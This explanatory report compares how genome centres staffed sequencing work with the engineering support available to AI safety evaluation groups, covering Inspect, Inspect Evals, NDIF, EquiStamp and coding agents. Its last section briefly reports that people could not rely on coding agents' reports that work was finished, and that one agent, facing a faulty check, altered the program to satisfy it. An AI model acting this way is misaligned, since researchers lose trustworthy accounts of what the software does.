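Particle physics collaborations divide technical duties among their researchers, but the laboratories that sequenced the human genome hired full-time staff for this work, many of them without research degrees. The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 with government and charity funding, set out to read the three billion base pairs, or chemical "letters", of human DNA. Most of the work fell to a few large centres, including the Sanger Centre near Cambridge in England and the Whitehead Institute's genome centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

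### Hiring and training at the Sanger Centre

Sequencing was at first done by hand, and everyone in the early groups did every step. Researchers ran DNA through a slab of gel, captured the pattern on film and read off each base with a ruler. Cordelia Langford, who used this method on a parasitic worm before joining the Sanger Centre, recalled in Genetics Unzipped's *Cordelia Langford* that it was slow.

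Machines that read fluorescent dyes made much larger teams worthwhile, but research groups could not afford them. In 1992 John Sulston, a biologist who led the British half of a project to sequence a nematode worm's genome, asked the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, for £40 million to £50 million over five years. Less than three years earlier, a grant of £1 million had seemed very large to him. The Trust agreed, and the Medical Research Council separately provided £10 million over five years to finish sequencing the worm.

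The new centre moved into its laboratories in April 1993 and grew from 15 to 80 staff within a year. *The Common Thread* (Sulston, 2002) describes how Sulston and Jane Rogers, a scientist turned administrator, placed their first job advertisements in the local evening newspaper. Their recruits ranged from school leavers to a philosophy graduate. Sulston cared more about practical competence than qualifications, a preference that had shocked his previous laboratory.

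He was slower to learn how to manage these people. He assumed someone would tell him if there was a problem, until a management trainer surveyed about a hundred staff and found they had a low opinion of their managers. The centre then introduced a more formal structure and gradually added levels so that people who did well could be promoted.

Sulston took it personally when people left, but he later decided that turnover was healthy, because the centre was changing so fast that someone who suited one stage might not suit the next. The people who left also took useful training into British industry. A centre with dozens of people doing similar work can accept turnover more easily than a safety group with one engineer.

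Some technicians built long careers there. Langford went from a series of technician jobs to a doctorate before becoming roughly the centre's seventieth employee. She saw the staff grow to about 400, all working on one project, and by 2023 she was running a scientific operations department of about 300. Others left science altogether. Amsen's *Life After Sequencing* describes a former Sanger production manager who became a schoolteacher.

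### From DNA sample to finished sequence

The Whitehead centre's division of labour is unusually well documented because the centre took in interns from a manufacturing programme at MIT. *Application of Manufacturing Tools to the DNA Sequencing Process* (Herena, 1999) follows a sample through the centre. Each "project" was a piece of DNA about 100,000 base pairs long, and the genome centres had to repeat the process tens of thousands of times to cover the genome.

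| Step | Who did it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Mapping group | Prepared a piece of DNA and worked out roughly where it belonged in the genome |
| Library construction | Four technicians, one of them in charge | Copied the piece, broke it into fragments and inserted these into viruses or bacterial DNA |
| Core sequencing | Eleven technicians under two senior ones | Grew and purified the fragments, added dyes and ran the sequencing machines |
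| Assembly | Informatics group | Used software to join overlapping fragments |
| Finishing | Specialist analysts | Looked for gaps and doubtful stretches, and ordered more laboratory work to resolve them |

Two other groups supported these steps. One ordered supplies and looked after the building, and the other developed new equipment and robots. Each group had its own manager, usually a scientist with a doctorate or master's degree.

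The centre aimed to finish 16 million base pairs between June 1998 and June 1999 at 50 cents each, which implies a cost of $8 million for about 160 projects. With such a definite target, managers could calculate whether a change was worth making. For example, technicians were testing 16 of the 96 samples on each plate. Herena calculated that testing eight would save about $16,000 a year and that technicians would mistakenly reject very few extra good plates. He also found about six weeks' worth of half-processed samples waiting in refrigerators, although processing took only about three days. He estimated from his model that eleven days' worth would keep the machines running 99 percent of the time. With fewer samples waiting, staff would also see the effect of improvements sooner.

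The centre was better at managing samples than its technicians' careers. Hourly pay was relatively low, and the most skilled people tended to leave. Technicians got raises by moving into management, which had few openings. Herena recommended that the centre pay technicians for learning new skills and train them to improve the process themselves. The centre raised wages but decided against the training, because it saw process improvement as the development group's job. That group built new robots quickly but lacked time to fix all their faults, so technicians had to stand by in case a machine went wrong.

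### Work that resisted standard procedures

Core sequencing gave fairly consistent results, but library construction, which technicians did entirely by hand, did not. About half of the projects failed an early check. The lead technician decided which ones passed, using her experience and rules nobody had written down, and she was due to leave within a month.

Herena tried to replace her judgement with a formula. Technicians grew a test plate for each project and counted the white spots, which were supposed to contain human DNA, and the blue spots, which contained none. The formula used these counts and those from a control plate to predict how many fragments would be useless. It seemed to work at first. In September 1998, 93 percent of the projects that passed the early check also passed the next one, compared with 76 percent in June and July. The figure then fell to 78 percent in October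 and 42 percent in November, and Herena never found out why.

A new machine for breaking up the DNA eventually helped. Ten of the first 11 projects to use it passed both checks. That is a small sample, but the machine removed a source of variation that the formula was only meant to predict.

Finishing was even harder to standardise. Gallien and Rosenberg (2003), in *Human Genome Project*, described a group of up to 40 analysts at Whitehead who filled the gaps left by the assembly software. Analysts had to guess which laboratory procedure would recover a missing sequence, because the best choice depended on the sequence itself. Each round of laboratory work took about three days and cost about $200. If a round failed, the analyst used what it had revealed to choose the next attempt.

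Gallien and Rosenberg's simplified figures show why this work was hard to schedule. Each attempt to close an easier gap, which a single DNA fragment spanned, took an hour of the analyst's time and had a 40 percent chance of success. Each attempt at a harder gap, which no single fragment spanned, took an hour and a half and had a 20 percent chance. An easier gap therefore needed 2.5 hours on average and a harder one 7.5 hours. The average project had 2.1 easier gaps and 0.5 harder ones, so the harder gaps were about a fifth of the total but took more than 40 percent of the analysts' time. About one in six harder gaps would still be open after eight attempts.

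Managers needed to forecast when the genome would be complete, and they complained mainly that the group's output varied so much from week to week. The centre's rules probably made this worse. Each analyst kept a project until it was done, however many gaps it had, partly because managers wanted people to feel that the work was theirs. Analysts could also ask for new projects whenever they liked, and many kept a mix of easy and hard ones to meet short-term targets. This made the weekly totals a poor guide to how much difficult work remained.

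AI evaluation includes both kinds of work, although this comparison is an inference that the genomics sources do not make. Running an established test on one more model resembles core sequencing because a safety group can estimate the cost and time in advance. Working out why an agent's score looks wrong is closer to finishing. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team could not have predicted how long it would take to discover that a scaffold had leaked test data.

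### How the Broad Institute combined production with development

The Whitehead genome centre became the core of the Broad Institute, which MIT, Harvard and Harvard's affiliated hospitals launched with the Whitehead in 2004. Eli and Edythe Broad, the founding donors, gave $100 million over ten years. By 2004, people at the centre had changed their minds about who should improve the process.

Chad Nusbaum, who helped run the sequencing programme, said in Bio-IT World's *The Broad's Approach to Genome Sequencing (part I)* (2010) that in 2000 the people in charge of the "factory" were biologists like himself, "amateurs really". They already knew as much about sequencing as anyone they could hire, so they recruited Robert Nicol, an engineer who had built refineries and power plants and knew nothing about DNA.

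In *Process Improvement as a Catalyst for Innovation*, a set of slides from around 2005, Nicol divided the history of sequencing into three stages. Craft production was slow and expensive and needed highly skilled people. Mass production was fast and cheap and could use less skilled workers, but it caused quality problems and was hard to change. The Broad was aiming for a third stage, in which the workforce could adapt as the technology changed. Its sequencing costs had fallen about tenfold since 1998, although much of the drop came from better machines and chemistry.

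In 2005 the Broad still had a separate research and development group, but employees rotated between groups. By 2010, according to Nusbaum, the people who ran production also did all the technology development. They worked on the production line and then took a short "sabbatical" to improve their own job or another part of the process. Nicol thought a separate development team would lose six months just on coordination, because it would have to perfect a method, train the production staff and then take it back when problems appeared.

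Nicol's slides give a small example of what technicians could add. A group coordinator and an MIT intern designed a new workstation for inserting DNA into bacteria. A research technician and some laboratory assistants then redesigned it, and the centre adopted their version. The wider reorganisation cut the time spent on manual work by 34 percent and halved the number of points where someone could mix up samples. The director in charge reported these figures, but they measure simple things that other staff could check.

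The Broad Institute separates "programs" from "platforms". A program, such as the cancer program, pursues scientific questions. A platform is a permanent professional team that has its own equipment and serves many programs. The sequencing platform had more than 110 staff around 2005 and could read 60 billion bases a year. In 2010, six of its leaders met every Monday to set priorities when projects competed for the machines.

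The platform also helped scientists plan work it could not yet do. If a researcher wanted to apply for $10 million for a project that needed a new process, the sequencing team estimated what it would take to build the process and included that in the proposal's timetable. One method for studying gene activity could at first handle only 10 to 20 samples every two weeks. When two or three groups wanted to run many hundreds of samples, the team redesigned the method for robots. Around 2005, a special projects team handled one-off requests, which kept those requests from disrupting the main production line.

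Scale also protected the Broad from accidents. In 2004 the first batch of a $1.6 million enzyme order from General Electric failed its checks. Nearly every team helped with the investigation, which took about five weeks. When a second batch also failed, the teams and General Electric traced its fault to the factory, where some vessels in a cold room were too warm. A laboratory that bought one bottle at a time might have blamed its own technique. General Electric replaced the enzyme, and production continued throughout because the Broad kept a reserve of an earlier batch.

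Even a large platform can run short of people. Big Think describes a period when demand for the Broad's sequencing exceeded the laboratory's capacity. Most of the staff worked nights and weekends, many were burning out, and there was talk of outsourcing. In 2010 Nusbaum had said that the machines were hardly ever idle. Running them constantly keeps down the cost of each genome but leaves the staff no spare time when something goes wrong.

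### What made production teams worthwhile

Sequencing suited specialised production teams partly because all DNA is made of the same four bases, so the Sanger Centre could use much the same equipment for worm, yeast and human DNA. Managers could also count the bases and estimate how many were wrong, so they could tell whether a change had helped.

The work also needed funders to commit large sums for years. According to Limn's *The Genomic Open*, the Sanger Centre bought 30 new sequencing machines in late 1998 at $300,000 each, a total of $9 million. The Whitehead centre bought 125, which would have cost $37.5 million at the same price. Such purchases make sense only if there is enough work to keep the machines busy. BioSpace's *Meet The Non-Scientists* later valued the Broad's machines at $24 million and put their output at about 900 genomes a week.

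Once a centre has this capacity, it can respond quickly to a new problem that resembles the old ones. The Sanger had never sequenced a COVID-19 virus when Langford attended an emergency meeting in London on 11 March 2020. A week later her teams had sequenced 100, and they later sequenced tens of thousands. Work on unfamiliar species took longer to standardise. For its twenty-fifth anniversary, the institute chose 25 British species whose genomes nobody had sequenced before, including the golden eagle, and each posed its own problems in handling the material and extracting good DNA.

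The production teams continued after the Human Genome Project ended. The Sanger Centre became a research institute with its own faculty, and in 2023 Langford's department could produce the equivalent of a human genome about every six minutes, for about $400. The Sanger Institute's *World class science one sample at a time* (August 2026) describes how its sequencing staff learn to use a new machine. A senior scientist or a specialist from the manufacturer trains the whole team. The person who will lead the new process then gets further training and passes it on to the others.

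AI safety groups meet only some of these conditions. They can count evaluation runs as easily as the Sanger counted bases, but a run loses its value once the test no longer suits current models. Few groups have five years of secure funding. A production team would fit best where many groups want the same established tests run on every new model.

Cheap, plentiful data can also influence which questions scientists ask. Fast sequencing encouraged scientists to favour broad statistical studies of whole genomes, which could use all the data, over detailed work on single genes. Similarly, an evaluation team that becomes very good at one kind of test could draw researchers toward whatever that test measures.

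### The software behind the machines

The Sanger Centre needed people to write software as well as run machines. Sulston expected to recruit Rodger Staden, who had written sequencing software at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology for years, at first alone and then with a growing group. Staden decided to stay there, but the two teams continued to work together. Richard Durbin, who had co-written the database for the worm genome, became head of the new centre's software group and later its deputy director. The centre's software specialists were therefore represented in its leadership, as few programmers in British universities were at the time.

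At the Broad, the production software group had its own director, Toby Bloom. Nicol said their two teams dealt with each other daily, because new machines changed the data as fast as programmers could adapt the software. The programmers had to track samples, laboratory steps and successive versions of each assembled genome, as well as the sequence itself. They also had to decide which data to keep. By 2010 the Broad had stopped saving the machines' original images, because it was cheaper to sequence the frozen sample again.

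Safety groups face a similar choice about whether to keep the logs of AI agents, but they can't always repeat a run. A company may have withdrawn or changed the model, so deleting a log can destroy the only evidence of how that model behaved.

Smaller laboratories can share the work of maintaining software. Technology Networks' *The Glue of Genomics* describes nf-core, a community that began at Sweden's national genomics facility and sets common standards for pipelines, the chains of programs that turn raw sequence into results. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, sponsors it, and Amazon and Microsoft provide free cloud computing. Most contributors are volunteers. Many presumably work in laboratories that use the pipelines, so their employers have a reason to give them time for this work. But a volunteer who changes jobs may lose that time, and the sponsors' money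 does not replace it.

### Bioinformatics core facilities

Most universities have nothing on the scale of the Sanger or the Broad. A bioinformatics core facility is a smaller, central team that analyses biological data for many research groups. Researchers typically bring data from an experiment and interpret it with the team. Alison Meynert, whose core team serves a British research institute, described this to Technology Networks as "a very collaborative process".

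Some of the work is routine. In April 2015 *Nature* published an article by Jeffrey Chang about the people who do these analyses. When rtliu (2015) posted *Core services*, a notice of the article, on a forum for bioinformaticians, one reader replied that a standard analysis of gene activity took perhaps 15 minutes to set up and less than a day to run, but that projects even slightly out of the ordinary were difficult. The reader pointed to the section of Chang's article headed "Routinely unique" and said that such projects came up all the time.

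Unusual projects make it hard to set a fair fee. Suppose a core facility receives 100 jobs, of which 90 are standard and take 15 minutes of staff time each, while the other ten take three working days each. At 7.5 hours a day, the ten unusual jobs use about 91 percent of the staff's time. If every job costs the same, researchers with standard data subsidise the unusual jobs. An hourly fee is fairer, but the core can't tell researchers in advance what an unusual job will cost. A core could charge a fixed price for standard analyses and treat the rest as research projects, with time for its staff written into the grant.

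That would also partly address Chang's main complaint, that biological data would keep piling up unless institutions recognised the people who analyse it as creative collaborators and gave them career paths. Sufi (2015), in *Applied bioinformaticians are a type of Research Software Engineer*, endorsed Chang's article on behalf of the Software Sustainability Institute and wrote that these bioinformaticians faced the same problems of credit and careers as other research software engineers.

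Universities also tend to define and reward achievements by discipline, as Lewis, Bartlett and Atkinson (2016) pointed out in *Hidden in the Middle*. Bioinformatics falls between biology and computer science. Computer scientists may find a careful analysis too routine, while biologists may regard it as help with somebody else's discovery. An engineer who writes evaluation software for a safety group could have the same trouble, because the code may not be new computer science and a hiring committee may not count it as a finding about AI.

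A large centre can offer its technical staff a better career without changing how universities judge research. About half of the Sanger Institute's workforce was technical in December 2019, according to Wellcome. Sixty of them managed projects for research groups or ran part of a major scientific pipeline. Their jobs required experience but did not require publications, and they could move into management. A core facility with three or four staff can make its analysts co-authors when they have helped to design a study, but it has no similar series of posts, so they may have to move to a larger employer for promotion.

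## Shared engineering already available to AI safety groups

Few safety groups could afford a technical staff like a genome centre's, but they can use software, computers and engineers that others pay for. At the end of 2026, free evaluation software was open to anyone, while free computing was mostly for academics with the right affiliation. Groups with money could also hire engineers for a few months. Much of this shared engineering depended on small teams.

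### The Inspect framework

In May 2024, AISI released Inspect, a free software framework for building and running evaluations. Researchers can use it to define a test's tasks, tools and scoring, run the test on models from different companies, and keep detailed logs. It covers much of what the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team had to write for itself. Anyone can download Inspect without applying, but users pay for their own models and computing.

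More than 240 people have contributed to the framework, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Its creator, JJ Allaire, founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops evaluation tools. In 2026 Anthropic handed its alignment testing tool, Petri, to Meridian so that people would trust the results as independent of any AI company.

Apollo Research dropped its in-house framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. However, Apollo expected to spend weeks moving its old evaluations to Inspect, and to wait longer for new features because outside maintainers might have other priorities.

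UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists 11 releases in October 2026. Some added new models, such as Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5. One restored access to Perplexity's models after the company moved them to a different interface, and another corrected two scoring functions that could give full marks when the reference answer was effectively blank. A group with its own framework would have had to notice and fix these things itself. Frequent releases also make some work for users. One release dropped support for older versions of Python, and another changed the order of text and images in some prompts, which could alter scores when a researcher reran a test.

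AISI's *Engineering Playbook* covers the systems a serious evaluation needs around Inspect, including places to run untrusted code, controls on access to model providers, and computers for hosting large models. It links to AISI's code where that is public. Because it is a guide, a group still needs someone who can set these systems up.

### Inspect Evals and its contractors

Inspect Evals is a separate collection of ready-made tests for the framework. AISI developed it with the London organisation Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute. Allaire announced it in November 2024 in *Announcing Inspect Evals*. From January 2025, AISI paid Arcadia to manage the collection.

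Volunteers wrote many of the tests. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week cohorts in which one technical project manager supervised five to ten engineers. Each volunteer chose a published benchmark, planned how to rebuild it in Inspect and then wrote the code, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed. The volunteers also ran a leading model on part of the benchmark and compared its score with the published one. If the scores differed by more than 5 percent, someone had to find out why. Such differences were fairly common because papers tend to leave out the exact model settings. AISI paid for development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy supported the volunteer programme.

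By autumn 2025 the collection had more than 90 evaluations, and its users included AISI, METR and AISI's American counterpart, CAISI. Arcadia Impact asked AISI to raise its funding from 1.5 to 3 full-time equivalents, but budget limits and a new requirement to include sales tax reduced the funding to 1.2. According to Arcadia, the AISI contract was worth £53,000 for September to November, and another $50,000 would bring the total to £90,000, enough for about three full-time equivalents, including managers. Donors on Manifund supplied the additional $50,000. At that rate, the same team would cost £360,000 a year, or £120,000 per full-time equivalent.

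Arcadia's staff aimed to respond to bug reports and proposed code changes within three days. They estimated that doing so more than 80 percent of the time took at least 68 hours of engineering work, apparently per week, and they expected to have fewer than 45. Users at AISI and CAISI had complained about evaluations that crashed, failed without anyone noticing or were hard to modify. Some repeated the quality checks themselves because they did not trust the code. Arcadia had reason to stress the shortage because it was asking for money, but its list of complaints about its own product is fairly credible evidence.

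### How a researcher's evaluation gets into the collection

By May 2026 the Inspect Evals collection had more than 120 evaluations in a single software package, an arrangement that its *About the Register* calls "not sustainable". Evaluations needed conflicting versions of the same outside software, so an update for one could break another. Thorough checks of every submission also took so long that they discouraged contributors. On 8 May the maintainers stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists it in a public register.

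Suppose a doctoral student has written a test of whether AI agents hide their mistakes, and wants other groups to use it. The user guide from Inspect Evals sets out the steps:

1. The student puts the code in a public GitHub repository, as a Python package that others can install. The package has to use Inspect and mark each task so that Inspect can find it. The student also fixes any outside data to a particular version.
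2. The student writes a short listing file with the test's title, description, tasks and maintainers. The file also gives a commit identifier, a 40-character code that picks out one exact version of the software. The student can add results from a trial run.
3. A script checks the file and generates a documentation page, and the student submits both.
4. Automated checks confirm that the repository is public, that the chosen version exists and that no other evaluation uses the same name.
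5. Anthropic's Claude reviews the code. It checks that the tasks look runnable and match their description, and it looks for security problems such as code that steals passwords or runs a model's commands directly on the user's computer. The student can appeal if Claude blocks the submission, and a human maintainer can overrule it.
6. A reviewer asks the people named as maintainers to acknowledge the listing, and then publishes it. Other researchers get a page of commands for downloading, installing and running that exact version.

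When the student improves the test, they change the identifier in the listing and go through the checks again. Until then, other researchers keep getting the version the student vouched for, even if a later change introduces a fault.

The maintainers have since narrowed who can change the code. In May, Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still invited bug fixes from anyone. By the 23 November release, *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the project limited code changes to contributors the maintainers had approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault reports it and uploads logs showing it, and the maintainers work out the cause. The project still invites new listings, but a student without approval may have to request one through an online form instead of submitting the file directly.

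| | Volunteer cohorts, 2025 | Register, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code is | In the shared package | In the author's repository |
| Who reviews it | A project manager and another volunteer | Automated checks, Claude and a human reviewer |
| Comparison with published results | Required | Optional |
| Who repairs it | The Inspect Evals team | The author |

The register makes an evaluation much easier to share, but users get less assurance that its scores are right. It also makes the author responsible for upkeep again. If a student author graduates and stops answering messages, the listing will still point to the old code, and nobody else will have a duty to repair it. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, now maintains Inspect Evals and continues to support the older evaluations in the shared package.

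### Shared computers with engineers behind them

Some safety research needs access to a model's internal calculations, but commercial services usually return only the model's answers. Researchers can examine models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public, but the largest of these need more graphics processors than most laboratories have. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, keeps large open models running on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois for many researchers to share.

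Researchers write experiments with NNsight, NDIF's free software library, and can test them on a small model on their own computer before running the same code on a large model at NDIF. Because the large model is already in memory, a job can take less than a second, and researchers don't have to reserve machines and load the model themselves. People who don't want to write code can use a web version.

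Anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the free computing to researchers and educators who have a US affiliation or collaborator and register for an access key. A British university lab would therefore need an American partner. Researchers also can't use NDIF to study the internals of models whose weights companies keep private, such as Claude and GPT.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) through a $9 million grant (Northeastern University, 2024). The grant runs from May 2024 to April 2028, according to HigherGov's copy of the public award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. NSF had committed $6.2 million of it by August 2025. NDIF's staff list includes a principal software engineer, two research software engineers and a technical outreach manager, alongside five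 professors.

Three engineers can run a national service for many users because they maintain one system and leave the experiments to the researchers, but they cannot give much time to any one group. NDIF's *Get Involved* directs users to a chat server and workshops for help. NDIF asks people who publish work based on the service to cite it and send an email. This should produce a list of papers, although some of those researchers would have found other computers. The project was still active in 2026, when NSF's progress report on national AI computing, *NAIRR at 2 years*, featured it. NSF is also establishing an operations centre for the wider computing programme that will support and train users.

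The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs specifically for safety research. Researchers use it free of charge, with support from a CAIS team. In spring 2025, the application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was closed to new applicants. According to the form, the cluster was primarily for professors because capacity was limited, although others could apply when applications were open. CAIS still listed the cluster among its activities in its internship advertisement, *Research Engineer Intern (Summer 2026)*, but a group planning an experiment can't count on getting access.

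### Engineers for hire

EquiStamp, an American company, builds evaluations and related software for other organisations. Its clients have included METR, AISI, the safety nonprofit Redwood Research and Daniel Kang's laboratory at the University of Illinois. Clients pay for the work, so no committee has to judge their requests, but a group without money for an engineer can't use the service unless a funder pays.

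EquiStamp's reasoning resembles the case for a university's shared pool of engineers. In a funding application, the company said that a safety organisation may need dozens of engineers for two to five months to build an evaluation, and then none until the next one. EquiStamp trains engineers to use common tools, mainly Inspect, and moves them from client to client. Baxter and colleagues had complained that contract programmers didn't understand research. Engineers who build evaluations for one safety group after another should understand it better, though the evidence so far is mostly EquiStamp's own client list.

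EquiStamp described itself as profitable but short of cash, and it was turning work down. It pays engineers weekly, while most clients pay about 30 days after being billed and the European Commission pays every six months. With $192,000 in the bank, it could pay at most about that much a month in salaries, enough for about 13 people at the $15,000 a month that the freelance engineer on Manifund asked for. If every client took six months to pay, it could pay only $32,000 a month, enough for two people.

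EquiStamp could not get a government-backed business loan because one of its founders is British. It sought $400,000 through Manifund, which approved the money as an investment instead of a gift. If EquiStamp does well, the proceeds will go back into a fund for more safety grants. By spring 2026, EquiStamp was also advertising data annotation and project management in *Research Operations for AI Safety*, where it described itself as a public benefit corporation, a business with a social purpose written into its legal form.

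### Help for members of AI institutes

Large AI research institutes can give their own researchers services that a small laboratory could not run. The Vector Institute's AI engineering team hosts models that researchers use through a common interface, so a laboratory doesn't have to install and run each model itself. An earlier guide from the institute offered the service to all "community members". In the newer version of the institute's *Getting Started*, a faculty member has to request access by sending the engineers a list of students' email addresses.

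Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, offers computing to faculty elsewhere in the university. For its 2026 awards, it invited proposals for up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days, or about 46,000 GPU-hours. This would be enough for a substantial experiment, but the award is for computing time, so the laboratory would still need someone to prepare the code.

A safety group at one of these institutions may get a lot of help for free. An independent nonprofit would first have to find a faculty collaborator, whose interests would influence which projects it could run.

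### Grants that pay for engineers

AISI has paid for engineering both by contract and through a grant programme. The contract paid for maintenance of Inspect Evals, a tool that AISI's own staff used. The grant programme, the Alignment Project, helped start a research team at Arcadia. Draganov and Robertson, who help run that team, wrote that Arcadia applied with a plan to hire researchers who would collaborate with AISI. The team has eight members and works closely with AISI's alignment staff. A new group could learn a lot from this kind of research collaboration, but it would not get an engineer from it.

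NSF funds NDIF's engineers as part of a national facility, so their funding lasts longer than that of most individual projects, and hundreds of universities can use their work. A safety group could not use the same grant to hire its own engineer.

Manifund's donors have funded engineers more directly. Anthony Duong, the freelance engineer who asked for a month's pay to work on Inspect, worked for seven months. He reported on Manifund that the maintainers accepted 56 of his changes across four related projects, and that Meridian Labs based one of its packages and part of another on his code. The count doesn't show how hard or important each change was, but Meridian's use of the code is good evidence that it was useful. A donor decided to pay for the second month after seeing the first month's work, so small grants can be a cheap way to try out an engineer.

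### Upkeep and long-term help

Duong worked the last five of those seven months unpaid while he looked for longer-term funding. Few engineers could afford to do that, and the maintainers of a widely used tool cannot rely on unpaid work. Arcadia's $50,000 was likewise meant to last only until Arcadia found other funders. Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, who each directed some of that money to Arcadia, thought a larger funder should take over. Hobbhahn suggested hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

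AISI and Meridian still maintain Inspect, so the framework's upkeep is more secure than that of the evaluations built with it. The register has made authors responsible for their new evaluations, and the author is often a student or a researcher on a short contract. A funder could pay Generality Labs or another team to take over the most useful evaluations when their authors move on. It would have to choose carefully, because repairing a test that no longer distinguishes between models would waste an engineer's time.

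None of these services gives a small group its own engineer for several years. The teams behind Inspect and NDIF improve shared tools, and the institutes mainly offer access to models and computers. EquiStamp comes closest, but its projects usually last two to five months. Such short projects suit a lab that needs a single benchmark built to a clear plan better than a lab whose questions change every few weeks, because the engineers may be busy with another client when the plan changes.

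## What AI coding agents change about the need for engineers

A lab whose questions change every few weeks gets little help from an engineer on a short contract, but it can give a coding agent a new task at any time. Agents may therefore suit the groups that existing shared services serve worst. Whether such a group still needs an engineer depends on how much of the job is writing code and who would do the rest.

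### The case for doing without an engineer

Coding agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR measures this by timing human experts on a set of tasks and finding the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, or two working days. Software is one of the agents' strongest areas. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that the equivalent task length was 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires seeing and using a computer screen.

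Agents cost much less than people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that put no limit on its developers' use of AI. By April 2026, the company was spending an average of $856 per developer per month on the coding agent Claude Code. The freelance engineer on Manifund asked for about 17 times as much. An agent also starts immediately, whereas a researcher who just misses an ICCS deadline can wait more than four months.

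In many labs, if an agent didn't write the code, a hurried student realistically would. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, cites a study of more than 9,000 published scripts in the statistical language R, 74 percent of which failed on the first run in a clean environment. An agent could do better than that without being as good as a professional engineer.

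Agents may also help maintain code. Lorena Barba, a principal investigator at George Washington University, spent years urging researchers to write tests and document their decisions, with modest success. This work takes time up front, and its benefits come much later. Barba (2026) argues in *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* that agents have changed this trade-off. An agent can draft a test or a note explaining a design choice, then read it at the start of its next session, so the researcher benefits at once. The notes would also help whoever takes over the code when a student leaves. But Barba insists that the researcher still has to check the drafts, because a test that nobody reads is worthless.

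### The reply from research software engineers

In *Can an AI-Coding Agent Replace an RSE?* (July 2026), Harwood, who leads Manchester's pool, welcomed agents for small, clearly described tasks. He argued that they reduce the effort of writing code but not of exercising judgement. An engineer with a working script still asks whether it handles unusual data, whether other people can reproduce its results, and whether anyone will understand it after the grant ends. Harwood expects these questions to take up more of the job. He pointed out that compilers, which translate programming languages into machine instructions, did not make programmers unnecessary.

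An engineer at the Netherlands eScience Center who signs as "ole" made a similar argument in *Research Software Engineers and generative AI* (October 2026). Ole called code a liability and said its value lies in what it lets scientists do. In Ole's view, a person who uses AI to search a large code base for faults stays in control, but one who has to produce three dashboards and two papers in a day ends up approving work they have no time to check, and takes the blame if it is wrong. Ole would let agents write unit tests, which check small parts of a program, but probably not design the program's overall structure.

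Manchester and Ole both have a stake in whether engineers are still needed. Manchester charges research projects for its engineers' time, and Ole works for a centre that supplies engineers. Ole was not worried about jobs, arguing that there are far too few research software engineers for the number of researchers. Neither gave measurements.

Harwood's broadest claim is that agents do not truly understand the aim of the research and so will probably always produce some code that looks right but is wrong. That may be true, but students and engineers also produce such code. A safety group deciding whether to hire needs to know how often agents make these mistakes and whether its researchers would catch them.

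Agents can also do more without close supervision than Ole's advice implies. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026) is a case study of an experienced engineer who released a product after reading little of the code agents had written. He used his knowledge of software engineering to design the product, clarify the requirements and decide how to test the result. Because the study covers only one expert, it can't show how a doctoral student would manage.

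Even if judgement is now the scarce part of the work, safety groups may not need a separate engineer to provide it. A biologist who can't read code needs someone else to judge it, but many safety researchers program well, and groups such as METR hire people to do both jobs. These researchers are more likely to lack time than skill, because a postdoc who needs papers for the next job has little reason to spend a week checking software that already runs.

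### What happened when agents rewrote scientific software

Li and colleagues' paper, which OpenAI published in July 2026, reports on eight projects, most of them in genomics and related fields. The people who ran the projects described what the agents did and how they checked the agents' work. Five of the projects show how varied the work was.

| Software | What agents did | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
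| HI.SIM, which simulates DNA sequencing | Made small changes to speed it up | Output identical to the original | 31% less running time |
| MHCflurry, which predicts what immune cells will detect | Moved it to a new machine-learning library, changing nearly 10,000 lines | Same predictions within small tolerances | Released as a new version |
| rustar-aligner, which matches RNA sequences to a genome | Rewrote more than 20,000 lines of an unmaintained program | Comparison with the old program | Over 99.8% agreement on 10,000 yeast sequences |
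| RustQC, which checks the quality of sequencing data | Combined 15 tools into one | Comparison with the old tools | 15 minutes instead of 15.5 hours |
| bayesm, a set of statistical models | Rewrote some models and added new methods | Statistical tests | Rewrite met its targets; additions were at first faulty |

HI.SIM is the best evidence for doing without an engineer. The agent needed essentially no human help after the first prompt and built its own tests. But the task was narrow and had a perfect check, which was whether the new output exactly matched the old output.

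In the other seven projects, people put much of their effort into deciding what would count as correct and investigating discrepancies. They could not rely on an agent's report that it had finished. To get rustar-aligner beyond 90 percent agreement with the old program, people had to trace individual sequences through both. In another project, a faulty check reported a nonexistent problem, and the agent changed the program instead of the check. The new bayesm methods gave results that looked plausible until further statistical tests exposed the faults.

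Safety groups have work of both kinds. A researcher who moves a published benchmark to Inspect can compare the new scores with the old ones, as the Inspect Evals volunteers did. A new test of whether agents hide their mistakes has no earlier version, so it is closer to the bayesm additions. Someone has to build cases with known answers and then decide whether the test measures what the group intended.

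OpenAI sells coding agents, and three of the field report's authors work there, including both corresponding authors. OpenAI staff also contributed to three of the eight projects, and one employee ran HI.SIM, the only project that needed almost no supervision. Li and colleagues gathered the projects after they were finished, so failed attempts are probably missing, and they did not independently reproduce every result. Their conclusion that checking is still the bottleneck is more credible because it does little to help OpenAI sell agents. But agents have improved since these projects, so people may now have less left to do.

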